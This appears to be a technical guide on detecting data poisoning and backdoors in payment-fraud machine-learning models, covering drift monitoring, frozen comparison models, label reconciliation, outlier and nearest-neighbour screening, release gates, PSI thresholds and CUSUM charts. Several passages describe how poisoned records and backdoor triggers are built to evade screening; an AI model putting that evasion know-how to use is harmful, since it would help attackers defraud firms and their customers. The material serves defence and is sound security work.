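A new model release probably contributed to the retailer's poor result. It produced a very high peak in the JSD of one dataset, and the signal then settled into a different normal range. The researchers had also lowered the retailer's threshold to the 85th percentile because they expected more anomalies there. They suspect this threshold was too low for the months before the release and caused false alerts.

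The jump in scores when a new model version is released makes poisoning harder to detect, because a poisoned model first affects decisions on the day of its release. Staff expect scores to shift that day and may dismiss the alert. The monitor should therefore record every release and avoid comparing scores from two model versions as if they came from one.

The test measured whether experts found the reports convincing. Nobody had a complete list of the attacks, so the test could not show how many SAMM caught or missed. It also included no known case of poisoning.

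### What has followed SAMM

Feedzai's next published system monitors the model's inputs. *Lightweight Automated Feature Monitoring for Data Streams* (Conde, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that compares each feature with a fixed reference period, such as the months of data used to train the model. The system first samples many moments within that period to measure how far each feature normally differs from its overall distribution. It then raises an alert only if the current difference would be rare by that standard, after correcting for testing hundreds of features at once.

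Each feature also has separate bands for missing values and for values above or below the range in the reference period. These bands help detect poisoning through a supplier or a pipeline, where the first sign may be a field that has gone blank or a value not seen before.

At one merchant, the system reacted within days when billing ZIP codes began to go missing, while the merchant's team had taken months to notice. In another case, it raised an alert about a surge in card registrations that the team did not know about. The number of registrations was not a monitored feature, but related features had changed enough to reveal the surge.

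The researchers also introduced an error of their own by converting 10% of payment amounts in a public dataset from dollars to cents for a month. The signals began to move as soon as the error started, for the amount and for features calculated from it, such as a card's average payment. The KS statistic was the most sensitive measure for numerical features and JSD the least. JSD is still better for categories such as merchant type, which have no natural order.

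All of these were data errors or bursts of activity that affected many records. The attack in Paladini's experiment on bank transfers needed only 55 to 114 records, and nothing in this test suggests that feature monitoring would have detected them.

Feedzai says on its website that the system took one day to find missing values and changes in customer behaviour at a large European bank. This is a vendor's account of its own product, with no figures for false alerts.

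In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express adapted statistical process control, which factories use to detect when a production line leaves its normal range. They report that it detects real changes more often than earlier methods when computing power is limited. They also address how to keep monitoring after a first alert, when the data may already differ from the original reference. They study drift in general and do not test poisoning.

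Independent evidence on monitoring remains scarce. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation and only nine reported one in live production.

### Decisions and analyst overrides

In a post on the engineering blog of the digital bank Nubank, Almeida advises teams to base alerts on decisions, such as loans granted or purchases refused, rather than on raw scores or features. Attackers want a particular decision, and a small change in score may be enough to get it. In one of the post's examples, a fictional car insurer suddenly approves more claims while its average score barely moves.

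An example alert in the article goes off when refusals of card purchases over the past six hours are more than 20% below the same figure a week earlier. The invented firm holds about 125 payments in six hours, so its equivalent alert would go off when that number fell below about 100. With counts this small, chance alone would trigger the alert about once a week, even if payments arrived at a constant rate.

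Almeida recommends tracking the 1st, 10th, 90th and 99th percentiles of each feature as well as its average, because an attack may affect only extreme values. Almeida also advises monitoring raw inputs separately from the features calculated from them. If an attacker enters false incomes on loan applications, for example, the change may be obvious in the incomes but hard to recognise after several steps of processing.

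The article is about evasion. Much of its monitoring advice also applies to poisoning, but its main remedy, frequent and preferably automated retraining, would train the model on any undetected attacks.

Alerts based only on decisions also come late, because the decisions change after a poisoned model has gone live. Unusual inputs may appear weeks earlier, while the firm can still keep them out of training. It makes sense to alert someone at once when decisions change suddenly and to review changes in inputs daily.

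Analysts' decisions are the closest thing to an early label. An analyst overrides the model by reversing its decision, for example by releasing a payment that the model held. Suppose that analysts at the invented firm normally release 350 of the 500 payments held each day and confirm the other 150 as fraud. If a poisoned model stops holding 20 of those frauds, the number held falls to 480 and the release rate rises from 70% to 73%, a change too small to notice on a single day.

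False disputes should be easier to detect. If they have led the model to flag an honest merchant's payments, analysts will suddenly be releasing dozens of them. The firm should track overrides by merchant and by analyst, because a reviewer who releases far more payments than colleagues with similar cases may be careless or corrupt. It should also record changes in staffing and review instructions, because either can shift the override rate even if the model hasn't changed.

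### Monitoring by segment

Totals can hide an attack on one part of the business. Suppose the invented firm processes 1,000 gift-card purchases a day and normally holds 50 of them. After a poisoned model goes live, it holds only 10. Gift-card holds have fallen by 80%, but the firm's total holds have fallen only from 500 to 460, which could be mistaken for a quiet day.

Almeida suggests dividing payments by type (in person, contactless or online), customers by income, and visitors by whether they use a browser or a phone. To detect poisoning, the firm should also separate the groups an attacker can most easily create or influence, such as newly registered merchants, new accounts, and customers whose data come from one supplier. Naveed and colleagues found that detection within subgroups receives less attention than measures such as overall distribution distance.

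Smaller segments give noisier readings and more chances of a false alert. If a segment has five holds a day, a firm may need a week of data before it can tell a real fall from random variation. The firm can check a few broad segments every hour and many narrow ones once a day or once a week. An attacker who spreads the activity thinly over many segments can still escape notice.

### Paydays, sales and other regular changes

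Comparing today's data with the past three days works badly when customers' behavior follows the calendar. People make larger payments after payday, for example, so the monitor raises the same alert every month until staff learn to ignore it. Pinto and colleagues suggest building the reference window from matching periods, such as the same hours on several previous days. They left this for future work because their datasets did not have the problem.

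The same idea extends to paydays. Suppose the invented firm usually holds 0.5% of payments but held about 0.7% on each of the last three paydays. A rate of 0.7% on the next payday would be normal, although it would be 40% higher than the previous week's. A seasonal reference also reveals rates that are too low. If the firm holds only 0.5% on a payday, the rate matches the previous week's but is nearly 30% below the usual payday rate. A model poisoned to approve large payments could cause this shortfall.

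To handle calendar effects, Conde and colleagues' system instead learns the full range of variation in the reference period. This prevents many false alerts, but the system may fail to flag payday-like behaviour on a day that isn't a payday.

An annual sale is harder to monitor, because the best comparison is a year old and a different model produced those scores. If the firm has kept last year's features and still calculates them in the same way, it can run them through the live model and compare the resulting scores with this year's. It should also check whether the earlier sale included an attack, since a contaminated reference makes the next attack look normal. The effort is worthwhile because staff expect strange readings during busy periods, which a fraudster can exploit.

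### Comparison with a frozen model or a rule set

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy from its own scores. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 payments a 30% chance of fraud, about 30 should prove fraudulent, and the same reasoning yields estimates of precision and recall before any labels arrive. But Solozobov notes that these estimates become biased when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, and usually overstate the model's performance. Poisoning causes this kind of error. If a poisoned model has learned to give certain frauds a 1% risk, these methods will count almost all of them as correct approvals.

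A firm can check the live model without relying on that model's confidence by comparing its scores with those of a frozen model. The firm keeps an older version, never retrains it, and has it score current payments without affecting any decision. Both models score the same payments, so a change in customers alone cannot explain a difference between their scores. The firm can therefore use the comparison on release day, when the score distribution is hardest to interpret.

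Suppose the invented firm sets the frozen model's cut-off so that it would also hold 500 payments a day. In a normal week, the two models agree on 400 of these daily holds, and each would hold another 100 that the other would approve. After a release, the live model still holds 500 payments a day, but the number that only the frozen model would hold rises to 130. Gift-card purchases account for 35 of them, up from five. The overall hold rate would not reveal this change, but comparing the models' decisions gives analysts a group of payments small enough to review the same day.

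The review is necessary because a disagreement between the models does not show which one is right. The newer one may have correctly learned that a type of purchase has become safer. Disagreements of this kind accumulate as the frozen model ages, and a change in how the firm calculates a feature can make the frozen model's scores meaningless. The frozen model may also have been trained on poisoned data, so it is safer to keep several versions of different ages, each under separate access control.

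Solozobov calls disagreement between models the most promising signal for manipulation that leaves the inputs looking normal. If the models begin to disagree while the features stay stable, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, or deliberate manipulation, becomes more likely. The study did not test this because its public data did not include a second deployed model. Solozobov says large payment firms already routinely run candidate models alongside the live one. They can run a frozen model in the same way with little difficulty.

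Fixed rules can serve the same purpose as a frozen model, though more crudely. An analyst might write a rule that flags payments from any device used with five new cards in an hour. The firm then counts how many flagged payments the live model scores as low risk. Poisoned training data cannot alter a handwritten rule that isn't updated automatically, though fraudsters may learn to stay just below its limit. Rules also cover only the kinds of fraud people have already thought of, so they work better as a supplement to a frozen model than as a replacement.

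## Checking training data and new models before release

A conventional model learns nothing from a poisoned record until the firm trains on it. Each retraining is therefore a chance to keep the poison out, as long as the firm treats it as a gate and replaces the live model only after both the training data and the candidate have passed a fixed series of checks. The cheap checks should come first. Confirming where a file came from takes seconds, while some ways of testing individual records require training the model again for each one. At the invented firm, the monthly gate might run in this order:

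1. Confirm the origin of every batch of records and labels, and who has changed them.
2. Reconcile the labels with chargebacks, repayments and case files.
3. Have independent reviewers label a random sample again, including payments the model accepted.
4. Screen the remaining records for suspicious ones.
5. Train the candidate and compare it with the live model on the trusted set.
6. Run the candidate alongside the live model, then release it in stages.

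The Federal Reserve's non-binding *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that validation generally comes before a model's first use, and that the frequency of validation varies with how often and how much the model changes. A firm that retrains monthly has to decide whether each version counts as a new model. If it validates only once a year, it releases eleven of its twelve versions without validation.

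### Provenance and access logs

*Development-time threats*, part of the AI guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, recommends recording each dataset's origin, version, processing steps, checksum, and responsible team or supplier. For a risk control model, the firm also needs to record who or what set each label, when, on what evidence, and which label it replaced. The firm should add each change as a new entry instead of overwriting the old label, so that it can rebuild the training set as it stood on any date.

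Such records are useful only if a check uses them. OWASP remarks that this kind of inventory "blocks nothing until an organization builds a gate". For example, the training job at the invented firm could reject any batch with a missing source or a mismatched checksum.

Access logs can reveal changes that bypassed the normal process. OWASP suggests looking for edits outside office hours. A stronger test is to compare the database log with the case-management log. If a label changed in the database without a matching reviewer action in the case-management system, someone edited the database directly. People who can edit labels should not have write access to either log.

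A complete history proves only that a record has not changed since it arrived, so a staged purchase or a supplier's false data would pass all of these checks.

### Reconciling labels with other records

The next check compares each label with evidence that a different team or company holds. A "fraud" label should have a chargeback, a customer report or an analyst's finding behind it. A transaction labelled "legitimate" should have no fraud refund or open dispute. In lending, "repaid" should match money received in the ledger, and "defaulted" should match overdue instalments. Anti-money-laundering labels are harder to check because there is often no outside outcome to compare them with, so the firm can confirm only that the case file contains a reasoned decision and names the person who made it.

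Some contradictions have innocent explanations. A customer may dispute a payment because the goods never arrived, which is not fraud, or withdraw a fraud claim after recognising the purchase. The firm therefore needs to know how many contradictions it usually finds. Suppose the invented firm normally finds 60 a month that nobody can explain. If an insider relabels 300 confirmed frauds and the firm has already refunded nine in ten of the victims, the count rises by 270, to about 330.

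Reconciliation fails if one person can alter both sets of records. It also cannot find fraud that nobody reported, because no refund or dispute contradicts the "legitimate" label.

### Reviewing a sample again

Independent reviewers can find errors that are repeated across the firm's records, which comparing those records would miss. They should not see the stored label, the model's score or the first reviewer's name, any of which could sway them, and they should not choose their own cases.

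The firm should sample label reversals separately, because a random sample of all records is a poor way to find altered labels. If the 300 relabelled frauds are among 3 million records, a random sample of 3,000 contains 0.3 of them on average. If the firm reversed 900 fraud labels that month, including the insider's 300, a sample of 60 reversals would contain about 20 corrupt ones.

The random sample of accepted payments, by contrast, is for estimating how much fraud goes unreported. Fraud is so rare that 3,000 audits a month might find none. The firm could then conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.1% of accepted payments were fraudulent, which still allows for some 3,000 missed frauds a month.

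The firm can learn more from the same effort by auditing more heavily among payments just below the cut-off and among new merchants. It should record each payment's chance of selection so that it can still estimate totals without bias. It should also keep choosing some audits at random from all payments, because a successful poisoner's payments may have very low scores.

### Building the trusted set

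These reviews also supply the records for the trusted set. A record should enter the set only when two reviewers independently agree on its label and outside evidence supports that label. The firm then permanently removes the record from the training data.

The invented firm might collect 50 verified frauds from each of 40 segments (2,000 in total) and 20,000 legitimate payments. If it set aside 500 frauds a month, it could build the set in four months and then replace the oldest quarter every month. That would keep about 8% of its monthly frauds out of training. Because every segment has the same number of frauds, overall recall on this set gives small segments more weight than they have in real traffic. That is useful for detecting poisoning, but the firm would have to reweight the results to forecast its losses.

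Model developers should receive results from the trusted set but not its records. If they test against the same records repeatedly, they may tune the model to those records, and an insider who knows which frauds are in the set can poison the training data in ways that tests on the set won't detect.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that trusted data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender with enough of it could train on that data alone. Few payment firms could do that. Two thousand frauds spread over 40 segments would make a small training set, though they are enough to evaluate a model. The trusted set is also biased, since most of its frauds were caught by the live model or reported by a customer.

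### Outlier screening

Outlier screening removes records that look unlike the rest. It takes little computation, usually one pass through the data and no retraining. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, tested it against attacks that calculate the most damaging possible records for a linear classifier. Those attacks don't require the records to be realistic, so the records lie far from genuine data, and filtering greatly reduced the damage. Label flipping did less harm to an unprotected model but was much harder to detect, because a flipped record's other fields are genuine.

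An attacker can also design new records to look ordinary. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) describes a backdoor for tabular data with both numbers and categories. The method converts each category into a number based on how common it is, then searches for one small set of changes that pushes any record towards the attacker's chosen class. The search penalises values far from the most common ones, so the poisoned records look more typical than many clean ones.

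The researchers poisoned 520 of about 26,000 training records for a model that predicts income from US census data. Isolation Forest, which looks for records that a few random splits can separate from the rest, flagged 520 records, all of them clean. DBSCAN, which treats anything outside a dense cluster as an outlier, flagged 94 of the poisoned records (18%) and 14,204 of the clean ones (56%). Picking the same number of records at random would probably have caught more of the poisoned ones.

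Tajalli and colleagues also attacked a public card-fraud dataset. When they poisoned 1% of it, an XGBoost model labelled 99.93% of the payments carrying the trigger as fraud, and its accuracy on ordinary payments stayed at 99.96%. For the reverse attack, which is the one a thief would want, they report that 99.87% of triggered payments were labelled legitimate. That figure is much weaker evidence that the backdoor worked, because 99.8% of the payments in the dataset are legitimate. Unless the test used only frauds, a model with no backdoor would do about as well.

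The amount of poison matters too. At the invented firm, 1% of a month's records is 30,000. If they all carried a false "fraud" label, fraud labels would rise from 6,000 to 36,000, and a simple count would be enough to stop the release. False "legitimate" labels would not stand out in a count, but an outsider would have to make 1,000 suitable payments a day to add that many. Paladini's attack on bank transfers used about a hundred records.

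### Nearest-neighbour label checks

A nearest-neighbour check looks for records whose labels differ from those of similar records. For example, it might find the 20 records most similar to a given record and count how many have a different label. The difficulty is deciding how to measure similarity.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Their attacker planted a backdoor by changing 1,500 labels, or 3%, without altering any photographs. In one version, the trained model classified 99.7% of trucks as deer when the photograph contained a faint pattern. A comparable attack on a payment firm would need an insider who alters labels and a fraudster who knows which payments to send later.

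Defenders often measure similarity using the internal features of a model trained on the suspect data. When most of the attacker's false labels marked dogs as cats, the nearest-neighbour check scored 0.546 on such features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.967 on features from a public image model that had not been trained on those labels. As a control, Dey and Islam trained the same type of model as in the first test on correct labels, and the check scored 0.995. The low score therefore came from fitting the false labels, which made the mislabelled photographs' features resemble those of their new class.

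Reading independent features was also faster. Checking the data and then training on what remained took 1.08 times as long as a single training run. Methods that first train a model on the poisoned data took twice as long as a single run.

A better detection score did not always lead to a safer model. In the dog and cat attack, one published method scored 0.959 and the researchers' preferred check scored 0.951. After each removed the same number of photographs and the model was retrained, the attack still worked 67.3% of the time with the first and 25.7% with the second. The score reflects how a method ranks all the records, but defenders delete only those at the top. Dey and Islam conclude that defenders should judge a check by the retrained model.

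Their preferred check, which compares each photograph with the average of each class, was the easier one to evade. When the attacker chose label flips to avoid it, it found 1.4% of them, while the plain nearest-neighbour check found 58.5% of the same flips.

The experiment covered one image dataset and one working trigger, and the public image model already recognised that kind of photograph well. Payments have no equally established public model. A firm could compare the raw fields, but it should leave out any feature calculated from labels, such as a merchant's past fraud rate, because poisoned labels would distort it too.

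The firm would also need a different rule for disagreement. When only 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, most neighbours of a genuine fraud may well be legitimate, so a rule that flags a label when most neighbours have a different one would flag correct fraud labels and miss frauds relabelled as legitimate. The firm would expect an average of 0.1 frauds among 50 randomly chosen payments, so a payment labelled legitimate is worth checking if five of its 50 nearest neighbours are frauds.

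### Influence estimates

An influence estimate predicts how removing certain training records would change a model, without retraining it. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses such estimates to find the groups of training records most responsible for a model's bias. It describes each group by a simple pattern, such as married men who work for the government part-time, and measures the group's responsibility as the share of the bias that would disappear if those records were removed.

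A fraud team could replace bias with missed frauds on the trusted set. If *M* is the number the candidate misses and *M₀* is the estimated number it would miss without the group,

responsibility = (*M* − *M₀*) / *M*

If a candidate model misses 16 gift-card frauds but would miss only 10 if trained without the records from one group of new merchants, that group's responsibility is 6/16, or 37.5%.

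The estimate avoids a full training run, but it can be wrong for groups of records. The simplest version adds up the effects of individual records and ignores how they reinforce each other, which is a serious fault when an attacker has created many similar ones. Pradhan and colleagues therefore use a more elaborate approximation that works better for coherent groups, though it can still be inaccurate when the group is a large part of the data. Their method also requires a model whose error changes smoothly with its parameters, such as logistic regression or a neural network, so it can't be applied directly to the decision-tree models that many fraud teams use.

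### Reject on negative impact

Reject on negative impact (RONI) tests a suspect record's effect by experiment instead of estimating it. In the original version, designed for spam filters, the defender trains one model on trusted records and another on the same records plus the suspect, then rejects the suspect if the second model differs too much from the first. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) explains that the threshold is based on the average measured harm from individual training records.

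Retraining the model without each record in turn would take too long for most firms. If one training run takes an hour, testing 3 million records separately would take more than 340 years on one machine. It is more practical to leave out a whole batch, retrain and compare the results on the trusted set. Testing forty batches, one for each segment, would take 40 hours. Because two training runs rarely give identical results, the firm should also leave out a few random batches of similar size to see how much difference is normal.

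Leaving out one batch at a time can miss poisoning if an attacker has planted the same pattern in two batches, because either one may be enough to produce the effect. The firm can reduce this risk by grouping batches that share merchants, devices or reviewers.

RONI can also miss an attack with a narrow target, because the model's average performance barely changes. *Oriole* (Chen et al., 2021) notes that this failure led to a targeted version, which measures the effect on one chosen classification. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) criticizes that version because the defender must know what the attacker is targeting. A payment firm can partly get around this by measuring the effect on every segment, but that won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the trusted set. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning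 Predictions* (2022) likewise criticizes data-cleaning methods that assume corrupt records will affect test results.

### Comparing the candidate with the live model

Comparing the two models on the trusted set is the most important check of the finished model, and the result depends on how the firm breaks down the figures. Both models should use cut-offs that would hold the same number of payments, which is 500 a day at the invented firm. Otherwise, one model may have higher recall only because it holds more payments.

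Suppose the live model catches 1,500 of the 2,000 frauds in the trusted test set. The candidate model misses six of those and catches no new ones, so its total is 1,494 and recall falls from 75.0% to 74.7%. Few people would delay a release over that. But if all six are gift-card frauds, and the live model caught 40 of the 50 frauds in that segment, recall there falls from 80% to 68%.

Since both models scored the same records, the firm can use an exact paired test, known as McNemar's test. It ignores the frauds on which the models agree. If the models were equally good, each of the six disagreements would be as likely to favour the candidate as the live model, so the chance of all six going the same way is

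*p* = 2 × (½)⁶ ≈ 0.03

If the candidate had also caught four gift-card frauds that the live model missed, *p* would be about 0.75.

A *p* of 0.03 would be reasonable evidence if the firm had suspected gift cards beforehand. It is weak evidence after testing 40 segments, because chance alone would produce an average of 1.2 results that low (40 × 0.03). It would not be significant after the usual corrections for multiple tests.

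The firm should still spend a few hours investigating. Analysts can look for a shared merchant or device among the six payments, and check whether the other 44 gift-card frauds have also dropped in the candidate's ranking without crossing the cut-off. The best test is a fresh sample of verified gift-card frauds. If the candidate does worse on those too, the firm doesn't need to correct that result for having tested 40 segments, because it chose this one before looking at the new data.

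The comparison should also cover the legitimate payments, to catch the effect of false disputes. It should include an older frozen model in case the live one is already poisoned.

Backdoors remain the main gap. The firm can change one field at a time in known frauds and see whether any rare value makes the candidate model's score fall sharply. With 50 fields and 20 values for each, that takes 1,000 changes per fraud. Testing every pair of fields takes 490,000, and a trigger may involve more than two fields. Software that tries to reconstruct triggers can also miss backdoors. Tajalli and colleagues ran one such tool, Neural Cleanse, on their poisoned neural networks, and it rated every one as normal.

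### Who approves the release

An automatic gate is fast and applies the same limits every time, even when someone presses for an exception. But an attacker who learns the limits can stay just inside them. A human approver can notice that six missed frauds share a device, a pattern the preset limits may not cover. But human approvers get tired of approving models that are nearly always fine, and they can be bribed.

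For a monthly model, software should be able to reject a candidate but not release one. A person examines the segment results and signs off on the decision, and two people must agree to override a rejection. The Federal Reserve's guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence and standing to get changes made, and it warns about conflicting incentives between developers and validators. The person who signs off should therefore not be the one who built the candidate.

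A firm that retrains every day cannot examine each version this closely. It can release small changes automatically and require approval when any segment moves beyond a set limit, but it should compare the newest version with both yesterday's and one from a month earlier. The guidance also accepts that a firm may urgently need to use a model before validation is complete, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in that case.

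### How often to retrain

If the invented firm trains only on settled labels, retraining more often would do little to help its model keep up with new kinds of fraud. Weekly retraining would cut the greatest age of its newest training record from 90 days to 67, but would require more than four times as many gates.

To keep up with new fraud, the firm has to use labels that have not settled, and these are the easiest to poison. One compromise is to add confirmed frauds as soon as analysts have verified them but leave out "legitimate" records until they are 60 days old. The firm must then adjust the training records' weights, or the model will overestimate how common recent fraud is. It should also reconcile new disputes before using them, because a campaign of false disputes would otherwise reach the model within days. In the meantime, analysts can write a temporary rule against a new kind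 of fraud without retraining the model.

Frequent retraining might also weaken a backdoor as the ordinary data changes, and Tajalli and colleagues suggest it as a possible defence. When they shifted a quarter of the training records in the census data and retrained, the attack's success fell to 19% for one neural network but stayed at 99% for another. The effect is too unreliable to justify retraining more often.

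Monthly retraining is a reasonable default for the invented firm. It leaves time for the checks, and the firm can still run an extra retraining if it needs to remove poisoned data quickly.

### Shadow running and staged release

In a shadow run, the candidate scores current payments while the live model still makes every decision. This tests the candidate on fraud newer than anything in the trusted set. Suppose each model would hold 500 payments a day, and 450 of those would be the same. Over a week, the live model holds 350 payments that the candidate would have accepted. Analysts review these anyway, so the firm soon learns how many frauds the candidate would have missed and whether they cluster in one segment. The live model accepts the 350 payments that only the candidate would have held, so the firm must arrange extra reviews for those.

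A staged release then gives the candidate a small share of real decisions, perhaps 5% for one week and 25% for another, before it takes over completely. This limits the loss if the earlier checks missed something. Suppose a poisoned candidate would hold ten gift-card purchases a day instead of the usual 50. At 5% of traffic, it would hold about four in a week instead of the expected 17 or 18. The shortfall is large enough to notice, and the candidate would have let through only a twentieth of the purchases it would have accepted at full release.

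The firm should divide traffic by customer, not by payment. If it divides by payment, a fraudster whose payment the live model holds can retry the same card until the candidate model scores it. The firm should also assign customers at random within each segment, so that a difference in holds between the two models does not merely reflect different customers.

Two weeks is long enough to compare holds and analyst decisions but not final outcomes, which take up to 60 days at this firm. Waiting for final outcomes would extend each release to two months and delay the next two candidates. A backdoor will also pass both stages undetected if the attacker doesn't use the trigger until the release is complete.

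## Setting alert thresholds

A monitor raises an alert when a measure crosses a threshold. A firm that sets the threshold too high misses attacks, while one that sets it too low uses up its analysts' time on false alerts until they stop taking alerts seriously. Many lenders avoid the choice by copying the usual cut-offs for the population stability index (PSI), 0.1 and 0.25, which aren't adjusted for how much data the firm has.

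### Where 0.1 and 0.25 come from

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces PSI and its cut-offs to a 1994 book on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 required no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 required investigation, and anything higher might mean rebuilding the model. Lewis did not link these numbers to a sample size or a false-alarm rate. Others have since changed them without giving a better reason. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper cut-off at 0.2.

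Two samples from the same population never match exactly, so PSI is above zero even when nothing has changed. If the reference sample has *N* records, the current sample has *M* and there are *B* bands, then with no real change

PSI ≈ (1/*N* + 1/*M*) × χ²

where χ² is a chi-square variable with *B* − 1 degrees of freedom. Such a variable is the sum of *B* − 1 squared standard normal variables, so its average is *B* − 1. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, studied this behaviour, and Potgieter and colleagues give the resulting cut-off for two samples of equal size.

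For ten bands, Purdue University's *Critical Values for Chi-Square Distribution* gives a 95% point of 16.919 and a 99% point of 21.666. Multiplying these by 2/*N* gives the values below, which an unchanged population would exceed 5% and 1% of the time.

| Records in each sample | Average PSI with no change | 95% point | 99% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.043 |
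| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 | 0.0043 |

When nothing has changed, PSI tends to fall as sample size grows, so larger samples can use lower thresholds. With 200 records in each sample, PSI exceeds 0.1 about 35% of the time by chance alone. With 10,000, a cut-off of 0.1 is about thirty times the value that PSI exceeds only 5% of the time by chance, so a substantial change can go unnoticed. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* suggests instead that larger samples may need larger thresholds because PSI tends to rise with sample size.

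Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a million datasets for each of several sample sizes, treating the reference shares as exact. With 50 borrowers, ten bands and no change, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of cases. With 500 borrowers and a real change large enough to give a true PSI of 0.1, it reached 0.25 in 0.03% of cases. A PSI of 0.1 is supposed to stay below a cut-off of 0.25, so the second result is not evidence that the rule fails, although they present it that way. The main difficulty is that nobody has shown that 0.25 is the amount of change a firm should care about.

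*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) recommends simulation for measures that the chi-square formula does not cover. The firm draws many samples from the reference shares, each the same size as the current sample. It then calculates the measure for each one and uses a high percentile of the results as its cut-off.

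### Deciding how much change matters

The invented firm has so many payments that a purely statistical cut-off would flag trivial differences. If the firm compares a day's 100,000 payments with a reference period of 3 million, the 99% point for PSI is about 0.0002. Real payments vary more than the formula assumes, because one customer makes many payments and weekends differ from weekdays, so a cut-off of 0.0002 might produce an alert almost every day. But a cut-off of 0.1 would miss the earlier example in which the riskiest tenth of scores lost a fifth of its payments, because PSI was only 0.008.

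Potgieter and colleagues propose deciding in advance how far any band's share may move, and raising an alert only when the data show a larger movement. Their measure is

PRS = Σ (*cᵢ* − *rᵢ*)² / *rᵢ*

where *rᵢ* and *cᵢ* are the reference and current shares. PRS is almost equal to PSI when changes are small. If δ is the largest tolerable movement and the number of bands is even, the cut-off comes from a chi-square distribution shifted upwards by

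λ = *M* × δ² × Σ (1/*rᵢ*)

Suppose the invented firm tolerates a change of half a percentage point in each of ten equal bands, so λ = 100,000 × 0.005² × 100 = 250. The 95% point of the shifted distribution is about 313, and dividing by 100,000 gives a cut-off of about 0.003. The fall in the riskiest tenth would exceed it. A tolerance of one percentage point gives a cut-off of about 0.011, which the firm could use as a second, more serious alert level.

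The paper recommends tying δ to sampling error, which makes the tolerance shrink as the sample grows. With the settings used in the paper's examples, the invented firm would tolerate a movement of only about 66 payments per band and would again investigate trivial changes. A large firm should base δ on how large a change would have to be to affect its losses or its customers.

In data from a South African lender, Potgieter and colleagues found a portfolio of 10,000 borrowers in which some bands had shrunk by 15% and others had grown by 20%. PSI was 0.014, well inside Lewis's safe range, while PRS reached its most serious warning level. Potgieter and colleagues don't report whether the lender's model had become less accurate, so their result shows that PRS is more sensitive, but not that the extra alerts were useful. Before adopting any cut-off, a firm should apply it to several months of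 its own past data and count the alerts.

### Small changes that persist

A daily threshold ignores what happened the day before, so it can miss a modest change that lasts for weeks. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the daily differences. To watch for a fall, the firm first converts each day's value *xᵢ* into a shortfall measured in standard deviations,

*yᵢ* = (μ − *xᵢ*) / σ

where μ is the normal average and σ the normal standard deviation. It then calculates

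*Cᵢ* = max(0, *Cᵢ₋₁* + *yᵢ* − *k*)

and raises an alert when *C* exceeds the decision limit, *h*. The allowance, *k*, stops ordinary variation from building up, and *C* cannot fall below zero, so a run of good days does not give an attacker credit to use later. To watch for a rise as well, the firm runs a second sum with the sign of *yᵢ* reversed.

Suppose the invented firm normally holds 50 gift-card purchases a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. A poisoned model goes live on day 2.

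| Day | Purchases held | Shortfall *y* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 41 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 36 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 45 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 33 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 40 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 35 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 38 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 37 | 1.3 | 5.5 |

The chart raises an alert on day 9. A rule that reacts only when a single day is three standard deviations from normal would have needed a day with fewer than 20 holds.

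Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that *k* should be half the size of the change the firm most wants to catch, so 0.5 suits a change of one standard deviation. The choice of *h* then sets the average run length, which is the mean number of observations before an alert. A firm wants this to be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives these average run lengths for charts that watch for both rises and falls:

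| Change, in standard deviations | Three-standard-deviation rule | CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) | CUSUM with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

CUSUM detects a change of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the three-standard-deviation rule and raises fewer false alerts. The three-standard-deviation rule is slightly faster for very large changes, so factories often run both, according to the textbook.

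The head start in the last column means starting *C* at half of *h* instead of zero. A payment firm could do this whenever it releases a model, but false alerts would be slightly more frequent.

These run lengths assume the firm knows the true average and standard deviation. In practice it estimates them from past data, and if it underestimates the standard deviation, it gets more false alerts than it planned. In the textbook's example with 100 past observations, the analyst had to widen the limits of a similar chart by about 15% to be 90% sure of reaching the intended run length. The figures also assume each day is independent of the last, so a firm should remove weekday and payday patterns before applying the chart. According to iTeh's *Control charts*, the international standard for CUSUM charts covers counts, such as daily holds, as well as measured quantities.

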